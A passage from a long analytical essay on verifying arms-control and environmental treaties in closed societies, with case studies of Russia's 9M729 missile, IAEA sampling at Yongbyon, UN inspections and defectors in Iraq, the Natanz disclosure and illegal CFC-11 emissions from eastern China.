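The INF inspections ended in June 2001, thirteen years after they began, as the treaty provided. Within a few years Russia was probably developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. In November 2018 the American intelligence chief, Daniel Coats, explained how Russia had disguised the tests (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). The treaty let a country test a missile to any range from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Either test alone could pass as legal, but together they showed that Russia had a banned missile on a mobile launcher.

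The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* cites press reports that American intelligence agencies had noticed suspicious activity by 2008. The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014. Russia denied that the missile in question existed until the Americans published its designation in late 2017, and then said that it could not fly as far as 500 kilometres. The treaty ended when the United States withdrew in August 2019, five years after the public accusation and about eleven years after the first suspicions.

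The American government has published its conclusions but little of its evidence. It says it gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis and the names of the companies involved. The coordinates could have come from sensors, but the names probably came from intercepted messages, documents or an insider.

Intelligence agencies could therefore detect the missile without inspectors in a country with little press freedom, but they had much more trouble convincing anyone else. A newspaper reader could see from the photograph and a map that the Krasnoyarsk radar was in the wrong place, but looking at a stationary cruise missile does not show its range. When Russia displayed the 9M729's canister to foreign officers in January 2019, the Americans stayed away, partly because they could not learn from a canister how far the missile could fly. Coats said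 that Russia kept asking for more details to learn how the United States had found out, so publishing better evidence could have made the next violation harder to detect. Russian journalists with access to the test engineers might have produced evidence that Washington could quote without exposing its own sources.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely admit as many inspectors as it would take to detect cheating because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the other side a dangerous military advantage.

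In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. Let *a* be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *q* the chance that the watcher detects it if it has not yet succeeded. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, an agreement deters cheating if

[*a* + *q*(1 − *a*)]*S* ≥ *aG* − *k*.

*S* is what the two states together save when the agreement spares them an arms race or a war, so it is also the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the new weapons would be worth to the cheater, compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying to build them. The cheater loses the reward if the watcher catches it, and also if it succeeds, because everyone then knows about the weapons. With invented values of 10 for *S*, 60 for *G*, 1 for *k* and 10 percent for *a*, the watcher must detect cheating at least 44 percent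 of the time. Raising *a* to 12 percent raises that minimum to 57 percent, so weapons that a state can build quickly need much closer watching.

If satellites and spies can reveal enough to deter cheating, the two states can agree without inspectors. If they can't, the inspected state has to give more access, which may also help the watcher in a war. Beyond some point the watcher would gain more by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the agreement. A deal is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely give enough access to deter cheating. If inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal in this model, however tempting it was to cheat.

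Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could hardly miss a battleship that took years to build. They never agreed to limit armies and air forces, because that would have required inspectors to tell civilian aircraft and factories from military ones. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have doubted that Britain could defend it. Britain had a free press but still had military secrets that inspections could expose, so openness does not remove this obstacle to verification.

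Coe and Vaynman also use the INF negotiations as evidence. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either. The scanner at Votkinsk helped solve this problem because it could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. The case supports the theory less strongly than it first appears, because inspections became less dangerous to the Soviet Union partly through being narrowed and partly through Soviet leaders changing their view of the danger. If the main evidence that the danger had become mild is that the leaders came to think so, it is hard to tell whether the theory explains their decision or only describes it.

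Coe and Vaynman argue from their theory that closed states should find inspection more dangerous. They compare a country where a free press covers military affairs and private firms own the sites to be inspected with one where the government controls the press and the army owns the sites. Inspectors in the first would learn little that foreigners couldn't already read, but in the second they might discover corruption, a weak economy or discontent among the officers, which the government wants to hide from its own people as well as from foreigners. They also expect open states to be easier to monitor from outside. A closed state would then need more inspection to satisfy its rivals, and each visit would be more dangerous for it. Coe and Vaynman expect pairs of open rivals to reach more agreements than other pairs, but leave testing that prediction to later research.

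In Coe and Vaynman's argument, political openness has a technical role in verification even if nobody ever blows the whistle. The argument also suggests that a closed state could make verification easier without becoming open, for example by moving the activity an agreement limits away from its other secrets. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of civilian reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman consider this a reasonable compromise.

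### What satellites could count

The 1972 agreements worked without openness because they limited things that were large, few and slow to build. A prohibited silo or radar also looked different from anything allowed nearby, or at least stood where it was not allowed. Any violation big enough to matter took long enough for the other side to see it and respond.

Size alone did not guarantee detection, since some of the germ weapons plants were large too. The SS-23 missiles were distinctive, but mobile and few enough to hide among an ally's forces. The 9M729 closely resembled a legal missile. In these cases the United States needed inspectors, other intelligence or, for the SS-23s, a newly free East German press. A large data center is easy to see, as Daley notes, but satellite images do not show what its chips are computing.

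## Iraq and North Korea: inspectors, defectors and false witnesses in closed states

By analyzing dust, laboratories can detect traces of nuclear work that satellites cannot photograph. In 1992 North Korea let inspectors take dust samples at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. The country had no independent press, and its citizens could not leave freely or talk to foreigners in private, so the inspectors had to learn almost everything from measurements.

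### Plutonium that did not match its waste

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. Its first declaration, on May 4, listed a nearly finished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) reports that North Korean officials told the agency workers had separated about 100 grams of plutonium there, too little for even a crude bomb. The officials said the plutonium came from a few damaged fuel rods, processed in a single campaign in the spring of 1990.

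Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, of the radioactive waste and of the dust inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle purified plutonium. The dust contained a kind of clock. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. If *r* is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation is

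*t* = 14.3 × ln(1 + *r*) / ln 2 years.

An *r* of 5 percent means the separation took place about a year ago, 10 percent means two years and 16 percent means three. The samples from Yongbyon pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. A smear that mixed dust from two campaigns would give a date between the two, but mixing could not make one campaign look like three.

The plutonium also failed to match the waste. Fuel that stays longer in a reactor contains a larger share of plutonium-240, and chemical separation does not change that share, so it should be the same in plutonium and waste from the same rods. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and waste were like two gloves from different pairs, and that there should be two more gloves somewhere (IAEA, 1993). The agency also calculated that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor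 than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium.

North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes.

The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. North Korea would have gained a few tens of grams at most if it had secretly processed more fuel from its Soviet-supplied research reactor, but it might have several kilograms if it had taken fuel from the larger reactor. Using intelligence as well as the inspections, Albright put the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but warned that such estimates might be high because nobody wanted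 to be caught underestimating.

In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews for an American national laboratory, the senior IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls that the North Koreans, despite their government's secrecy, readily agreed to the samples because "they didn't know what we could learn". The agency had only just acquired the technique through its work in Iraq. A government can be surprised this way only once, but the method is not easy to defeat even for a government that knows about it, as South Korea later found.

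### The waste sites under the trees

A few kilograms of plutonium would fit in a fist, but Blix told the Security Council that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the inspectors looked for the waste. In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials visit a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory, where they saw a single storey containing some military equipment and nothing nuclear.

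American satellites had photographed the same building during construction, when it had two storeys. Workers had since piled earth around the lower one. The photographs also showed trenches between the building and the laboratory, which suggested buried pipes. Other pictures showed an outdoor site laid out like a waste store the agency knew at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, which also served a Soviet-supplied reactor. In later pictures, the site was covered with soil and planted with trees and shrubs, and the road to it had disappeared. The officials who had stood in the building could not have found the basement without equipment, and analysts would have missed it in a recent photograph, so they needed the old photographs to know what to ask for.

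North Korea had earlier invited the agency to visit any site it liked, but now refused access to both places. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. On February 9, 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits. The agency had never before used this power for an undeclared site. The agency's board saw the satellite pictures in a closed session and endorsed the request on February 25. On March 12 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On April 1 the board declared North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

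Within eleven months of North Korea's first declaration, foreigners had established that it was false, with no publicly known help from a North Korean informant. But they could not make the government reveal what it had left out. In June 1993 it suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a few days before the withdrawal was due to take effect, and then negotiated for a year without opening either site.

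In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor, again without the agency's safeguards. Inspectors had wanted to pick a few hundred rods from known positions, which would have shown whether the original fuel was still there. Operators worked around the clock with a new machine, and by early June the agency had lost the chance to choose its rods. The United States sought sanctions but struggled to overcome Chinese and Japanese opposition. After former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, North Korea agreed to freeze the program and let inspectors monitor the freeze, but not to let them determine how much plutonium it had already made. Washington accepted this because it cared more about the bombs North Korea might build next, and because refusing might have led to war.

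### A centrifuge plant inside a familiar building

Producing plutonium requires a reactor, which satellites can see and which gives off heat, but uranium can be enriched in an ordinary industrial building. On November 12, 2010, North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, and two Stanford colleagues into a plant at Yongbyon. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes looking down from a control room on two halls of centrifuges, spinning machines that separate the isotopes of uranium. An engineer said there were 2,000.

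Hecker had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it held equipment for making reactor fuel. His hosts said they had begun converting it into an enrichment plant in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled international inspectors. Officials had denied having any enrichment program on all his earlier visits. Hecker had suspected they had one but expected only a few small groups of centrifuges. He could not confirm that the plant was running. If it worked as the engineer claimed, the operators could rearrange it to make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year.

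Hecker worried most that another plant might exist elsewhere, since this one had gone "undetected in the middle of the Yongbyon fuel fabrication site". Analysts had been watching that site for decades. They could see a renovated building with a new blue roof but not what was under it. The dust samples taken in 1992 concerned plutonium in another building, and by 2009 nobody was there to take new ones. Hecker thought North Korea's purchases abroad indicated help from Pakistan and Chinese companies. Foreign estimates of the enrichment program had relied partly on those purchases and were far too low.

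Sixteen years later the government is still choosing when to reveal its plants. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) describes an IAEA report of August 28, 2026, that identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. State media had published pictures in June of the leader, Kim Jong-un, touring the plant. The agency identified it by comparing these with satellite images from the building's construction, and estimated that it could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. In November the agency reported an extension to the original enrichment plant, built between mid-September and late October, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

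A controlled press can therefore supply evidence, but only of what the government wants foreigners to see. North Korea now boasts of being a nuclear power, but if it were bound by an agreement and wanted to look innocent, it would not publish the photographs.

### Iraq before and after the Gulf War

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha in the 1980s and found nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret weapons program, some of it close to the sites they were inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's report to the US Congress, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). Iraq conducted enrichment experiments at Tuwaitha itself. Physics Today (1992) lists the other main sites, including industrial-scale uranium enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat and a bomb design centre at Al Atheer.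 The inspectors' job was to check declared material, and they had no practical way to search neighbouring buildings.

That changed after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. The Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It created a UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and gave both UNSCOM and the IAEA the right to go wherever they wanted. Iraq would remain under economic sanctions until it had disarmed.

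The first nuclear inspection, in May 1991, went well. Iraqi staff had moved highly enriched uranium from Tuwaitha during the bombing and buried it in farmland. They led the inspectors to it and helped measure it. "The initial omens looked good," according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), but the agency already knew about this material. In June, inspectors looking for undeclared work caught Iraqis removing equipment after the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved. According to an IAEA report to its board, the inspectors' photographs led them to conclude that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium with large electromagnets. Iraq admitted to the program in early July.

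With help from other governments' intelligence, inspectors took about two months to find what years of routine visits had missed. They now had the right to enter places that had been closed to them. Iraqi society had become no freer in the meantime. Saddam Hussein still controlled the newspapers, and his police still watched the scientists.

Iraq had granted that right because it had lost a war. It was also forbidden to sell oil freely, and ordinary Iraqis suffered far more from this than the officials who were hiding files. Many members of the Security Council had expected the inspections to take perhaps a year, according to a history by UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor. They lasted until just before the American and British air strikes of 1998, and resumed in late 2002 under threat of invasion. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), a study by a former inspector, classes them as "confrontational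 inspections", unlike the "voluntary transparency visits" in South Africa, which had already decided to give up its bombs. Few governments would sign an arms agreement that allowed inspections on Iraq's terms, and no one could impose such terms on the United States or China.

### Missing food for germs

The biological program took longer to uncover. Its main plant, Al Hakam, officially made protein for animal feed, a cover much like the Soviet program's. Nasir Hindawi, who had once headed the program, later told CNN that he had been under orders to say Al Hakam was peaceful. Because the inspectors could not rely on such witnesses, they turned to written records.

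Microbes need growth media, nutrient mixtures that hospitals also use in small amounts to identify infections. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM began drawing up what the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, calls a material balance. The arithmetic is that of any stockroom:

unexplained use = imports − remaining stock − legitimate use.

The inspectors could count the remaining stock, but they needed outside information about the imports, so they wrote to several governments in December. Israel supplied documents showing that a British company, Oxoid, had sold Iraq 10 tons of growth media in the 1980s, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. Inspectors found 22 tonnes of unused media in Iraq, but about 20 more were missing, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. Iraq said its hospitals had used the missing media. The inspectors rejected this because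 hospitals do not use those types of media in such quantities, whereas a factory growing germs would. The equipment at Al Hakam was also unsuitable for making animal feed.

A government that expects to be punished for admitting part of the truth has a reason to hold back the rest. Iraq told UNSCOM that it could settle the biological questions only after the commission had closed all its other files, as the commission reported to the Security Council in June 1995 (UN, 1995). On July 1, Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive biological weapons program, though it denied having put any germs into weapons. After the admission, the Security Council apparently put off any thought of lifting the oil embargo, according to *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions* (Aita, 1995).

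Measurement worked here in a closed society, but part of the evidence came from open ones. The inspectors could compare Iraq's claims with foreign sales records, which Iraq could not alter. The method would have failed if Iraq had made its own growth media or bought it from a supplier that did not disclose the sale.

### What Hussein Kamel added

Iraq admitted to its germ program more than five weeks before Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, fled to Jordan on August 8, 1995, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. Kamel had been in charge of all the country's weapons programs, and people often wrongly credit him with exposing this one.

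His flight nevertheless led Iraq to disclose much more. Iraqi officials could not know what he would tell the inspectors, so they hurried to disclose it first. They admitted that they had filled bombs and missile warheads with germ agents. They also handed over a large collection of documents from a farm and blamed Kamel for hiding it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Iraq released much new information about its centrifuges and the explosive part of its bomb design, but still understated what it had achieved. A 1999 report by UN inspectors divides their entire work in Iraq into the periods before and after Kamel's departure.

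The defection was thus valuable in large part because it frightened others into revealing documents, which inspectors could check against invoices, equipment and each other. It also helped that the inspectors were already in the country, whereas after Pasechnik defected, the Soviet hosts had more than a year to prepare for inspectors.

Kamel spent about three hours with the inspectors in Amman on August 22. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records that they relied on an interpreter from the Jordanian court. Kamel told them that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the inspections began, and that he had personally ordered the destruction of its chemical weapons. This was essentially true, but it was the part of his account that foreign governments were least willing to believe. Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret and kept poor records, and the inspectors wrote in 1999 that they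 still could not verify that its biological declaration was complete. They could disprove a false statement far more easily than Iraq could prove a true one, which puts a state that hides its affairs and controls its witnesses in a weak position when it finally tells the truth.

Kamel went home in February 1996 with a promise of pardon. He was dead within days.

### Scientists who wanted a witness

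Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a Security Council resolution that let them interview anyone in private. Dawn's *UN starts questioning Iraqi scientists* reported that the inspectors could also take scientists out of the country with their families, so that the police could not hold relatives hostage. No earlier inspectors had such broad legal power over witnesses in a closed state.

By January 28, 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 16 Iraqis for private interviews and held none, according to a press statement published by the IAEA (2003). One man came to the hotel with an official and would not talk without a witness. Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that such people might want "evidence that they have not said anything that the authorities did not wish", in remarks reproduced by the website Head Heritage. An Iraqi general said that his government had encouraged six scientists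 to speak alone and that all six had refused, Fox News reported in *Iraq Says Scientists Demanded Govt Officials Attend U.N. Interviews*. That may have been literally true, but a scientist in Saddam's Iraq could hardly have known whether the encouragement was sincere, and asking for a minder was safe either way.

The nuclear inspectors did somewhat better. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq gave them a list of 430 key staff from the old program, and they interviewed 17 people of their choice. At first those people insisted on an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone but wanted a tape recording, presumably for the same reason others wanted a witness. Only two spoke in private without a tape. The agency still found most of the interviews a significant help, probably because its inspectors knew the old program well enough to check technical answers against documents and equipment.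 UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* reported that UNMOVIC eventually got some private interviews too, including one of about four hours with a senior scientist.

No Iraqi scientists went abroad to be interviewed. *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003), a short item on Military.com, cites a January Washington Post report that such interviews had been "effectively" ruled out. Taking their immediate families along would not have protected the scientists' brothers, cousins and parents, and the inspectors did not want to remove people against their will.

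Where a scientist is interviewed affects how much a denial should count. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Iraq has banned weapons. Suppose also that if there are none, a scientist who knows the truth will always deny that Iraq has them. If there are some, the scientist will still deny it 95 percent of the time in front of a minder, but only half the time in private and abroad. Five denials in front of minders would then lower the suspicion only to 44 percent, while five abroad would lower it to 3 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation, like the leak formula, assumes that people decide independently. But it shows that a frightened witness's denial does little to help either an innocent government or the inspectors. In 2003 the scientists who denied that Iraq had weapons were mostly telling the truth, but their denials gave few people in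 Washington any reason to change their minds.

### Curveball

American intelligence agencies were more impressed by an Iraqi who did talk abroad, an engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence officers that Iraq made germ weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. American analysts did not question him themselves, but they relied mainly on his reports when they stated in October 2002 that Iraq had such laboratories. On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim to the Security Council. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that Powell's evidence for the claim came mainly from Curveball and reached the CIA only indirectly.

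Curveball's story was false. Investigators established after the invasion that he had been outside Iraq at times when he claimed to have been working on the weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. His German handlers told the same newspaper that his information was vague and mostly second-hand, and that they had warned they could not verify it (Los Angeles Times' *Curveball Saga*). They also doubted his mental stability. In 2011 he admitted to a British newspaper that he had made the story up.

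Inspectors had been able to check Curveball's claims before the war. Three days after Powell's speech, a UN team searched the site where Curveball said the trucks had operated and found a wall blocking the route he said they used to enter. UNMOVIC and the IAEA carried out 750 inspections at 550 sites between November 2002 and mid-March 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, and found no revived nuclear program or mobile germ plants. But Blix and his IAEA counterpart, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained that Iraq was cooperating better on procedure than on substance, and some old stocks remained unaccounted for. The invasion began on March 20.

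The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team that searched the occupied country, confirmed the inspectors' results. It found no stockpiles of germ agents, no mobile germ plants and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear program after 1991, according to the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to explain the mistake. The prewar claim that Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range did hold up. The commission found that the Pentagon service handling Curveball's reports had not tried to validate them.

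Careless analysts deserve most of the blame, but the closed society made their mistake easier to make. In a country with a free press, a reporter could have called Curveball's old employer or gone to look at the wall. In Iraq, the employer's denial would have had no value as evidence.

A closed society also changes the mix of people who come forward. Suppose an open country produces ten honest informants and two liars who want money, asylum or a war. A new informant then has an 83 percent chance of being honest. If fear reduces the ten to one but doesn't deter the liars, who invent their secrets and may already be safe abroad, the chance falls to 33 percent. The rewards and asylum that Szilard and later writers proposed would attract more of both kinds, so they are worth offering only if someone can check the stories. Curveball's story was hard to check because the trucks he described could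 move, so failing to find them in one place didn't disprove it.

### The exiles and Natanz

Iran offers a better example of what people abroad can do. On August 14, 2002, at a press conference in Washington, Alireza Jafarzadeh of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named two secret nuclear sites under construction, at Natanz and Arak. The announcement drew worldwide attention (Gerami and Goldschmidt, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*, 2012). No newspaper in Iran could have safely printed it. Iran told the IAEA about Natanz the next month, and ElBaradei visited in February 2003. He found a pilot enrichment plant almost ready to run and a far larger one under construction, meant for more than 50,000 centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003).

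Sources disagree about where the exiles got their information. Jafarzadeh (2002), in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, credited the group's own network inside Iran. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence supplied it. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2006) argued that someone had leaked American intelligence to the group. Arms Control Wonk (2007) cited reports that the United States had suspected the sites for about a year, based on satellite images and purchasing records, and had given the IAEA their exact coordinates weeks before the press conference. If so, the exiles were not the first to identify the sites, but they made public what governments had been discussing in private, and Iran then had to answer for it.

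They also got the purpose of Natanz wrong. Unlike Curveball's mistakes, this one did little harm, because satellites could photograph the two enormous holes at the site they had named, and inspectors could go and see what Iran was putting in them.

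## Banned CFC-11 from eastern China, traced from outside the country

In the 2010s, workshops in China made CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol. The treaty sends no inspectors into any country, but foreign scientists noticed the violation because the gas drifted past their instruments. The excavations at Natanz were visible from orbit, but satellites would have been much less help in finding these workshops, one of which stood behind a seafood-processing workshop in Liaoning province.

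CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, is a gas that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigeration and to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere it releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which industrialised countries phased out such gases by 1995 and developing countries by 2010, according to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024). China had help from an international fund. Governments monitor their own producers and report the results to the United Nations, as ZME Science notes. Since 2006 they had reported almost no production of CFC-11.

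### A decline that slowed down

Old foam still leaks CFC-11, so scientists expected emissions to shrink gradually rather than stop. In 2014 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration saw odd bumps in measurements of air collected in flasks at remote sites. According to Scientific American's *Mystery Solved*, he wondered whether he had made a mistake in the laboratory, and he and other researchers took three years to narrow down the source. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the concentration of the gas fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and only about half as fast after that.

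A simple balance turns concentrations into emissions:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total.

In the 2000s the atmosphere held roughly 6 million tonnes of CFC-11. A molecule lasts about 57.5 years on average, so natural processes destroyed about 104,000 tonnes a year. The total fell by only 0.85 percent a year, or 51,000 tonnes, so emissions must have added about 53,000 tonnes a year. By the middle of the 2010s the total was about 5.6 million tonnes and falling by 0.5 percent a year, which implies emissions of about 69,000 tonnes a year. With a more careful model, Montzka and colleagues estimated annual emissions of 54,000 tonnes for the earlier period and 67,000 for the later one, a rise of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

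The weak point in this calculation is the estimate of how much CFC-11 is destroyed. The gas breaks down mostly in the stratosphere, so a temporary change in the winds that carry it there could slow the decline in its concentration without anyone making more of it. Simulations suggested that such changes might explain up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. They could not explain all of it, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, and that difference did not grow in simulations that kept emissions constant.

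The observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii supplied another clue. In autumn, some of the air that reaches it comes from eastern Asia and carries other industrial chemicals. CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with those chemicals only after 2012. Montzka and colleagues considered whether old foam was the source, but its leakage rate would have had to double in fifteen years. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

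### Two stations downwind of China

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Readings there jumped whenever a plume of pollution passed overhead, and after 2012 the jumps grew. Weather data show where the air in each plume had been. The scientists could therefore treat each jump, *y*, as a sum of contributions from different patches of land:

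*y* = *h*₁*x*₁ + *h*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is the unknown emission from one patch, and each *h* is how much a tonne released there would raise the reading, given the winds. Years of readings under different winds can narrow down the unknown emissions, which a single reading cannot determine.

Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* gives this as 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The treaty's scientific panel gave a wider range in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). It put the regional increase at 7,000 tonnes, give or take 4,000, and its share of the global rise at 60 percent, give or take 40, so eastern China might account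 for anywhere from a fifth of the rise to all of it.

The rest could have come from places that no station monitored. Besides eastern China, the networks covered only the Korean Peninsula, western Japan, southern Australia, and parts of North America and Europe, according to Scientific American. They detected no significant increase in those other regions. The air samples also could not show which industry was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

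### What foam makers told buyers and reporters

By then, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that specialises in undercover work, had identified the industry. It began an inquiry in China soon after Montzka and colleagues published their results, with its researchers posing as buyers. In July 2018, ten months before the study by Rigby and colleagues, EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reported evidence that eighteen companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam.

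The companies said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative and made better foam. China was phasing out the main legal agent, HCFC-141b, while stricter building standards were increasing demand for insulation. One company representative said HCFC-141b cost $150 a tonne more, according to Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers* (2018). Traders told EIA that some firms made CFC-11 themselves, while others bought it from factories in undisclosed places. People at some businesses boasted that local authorities phoned to warn them before government inspections.

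Reporters heard similar things without going undercover. In June 2018, The New York Times' *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China* quoted Zhang Wenbo, a refrigerator manufacturer in Shandong, on why he had chosen the cheaper foam agent: "That's how we survived." While he was talking, four officials walked in and ordered his factory to close. Zhang said nobody had told manufacturers until the previous year that the gas damaged the atmosphere. Avipsa Mahapatra, EIA's climate campaign leader, told Scientific American that it was common knowledge in the trade that the substance was banned.

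The newspaper also found Chinese documents that described the problem before any foreign scientist had published on it. In 2016 an environment office in Shandong wrote of "quite vigorous illegal production" of CFC-11. In 2017 a provincial official, Shao Changying, published a report that said the foam industry was still using a large volume of it. According to a court verdict, one plant that the authorities shut in 2012 had made 1,100 tons in eleven months and dumped waste that killed fish at nearby farms.

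So a closed society had produced written evidence of the violation, some of it public, while Montzka was still trying to find the source of the gas. Few foreigners had any reason to look for a provincial report on foam chemicals until the air samples showed that something was wrong. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, analysts had used rumours to decide which satellite images to re-examine, whereas in this case people learned what to ask about from the air samples.

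It also mattered that the foam makers were private businesses. There is no sign that the central government had ordered them to use CFC-11, and national policy was against it. They could be fined, but they were not betraying state secrets, and most of those who spoke to EIA thought they were talking to a customer. A scientist at Biopreparat had no comparable business reason to describe his work to a stranger.

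A trader who says that most of the industry uses an illegal product may be trying to reassure a nervous buyer. EIA used the companies' answers to estimate that China emitted between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017, which is close to the global rise that Montzka and colleagues had calculated. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because EIA already knew the figure it was trying to explain and had to extrapolate from eighteen companies to an industry in which it thought up to 3,500 might have switched to CFC-11. Laboratory tests provided stronger support by finding CFC-11 in foam samples from companies that EIA had investigated.

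### China's response and the fall in emissions

At a treaty meeting in Vienna in July 2018, the Chinese delegation denounced EIA for "baseless accusations" and "illegal evidence-collecting methods". Yang, who was there, recalls that the delegation praised the scientific rigour of the article by Montzka and colleagues. That article was easier to praise because it had not named a country, but the delegates also objected to the kind of evidence EIA used, calling its sources unreliable. A government can attack a witness's honesty or motives much more easily than it can attack measurements of air samples from Hawaii.

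China nevertheless followed up EIA's leads. According to a letter from the Chinese embassy in London, summarised in EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, officials checked nineteen companies and at first found CFC-11 at only one, with six still under investigation. The traders may have exaggerated, or the companies may have removed their stocks, since the controversy was already in the news and some companies were used to being warned of inspections.

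The government then widened its search, inspecting 1,172 companies between August and October 2018, testing products from 394 of them and fining six, according to the *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) circulated to the treaty's members. In November 2018 China acknowledged that its system for monitoring such substances was "extremely weak". But *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, May 2019) reported a Chinese industry association's claim that large-scale use of CFC-11 was impossible, because sales of legal foaming agents matched the country's output of foam. UNSCOM had used the same kind of calculation in Iraq, but with foreign sales records.

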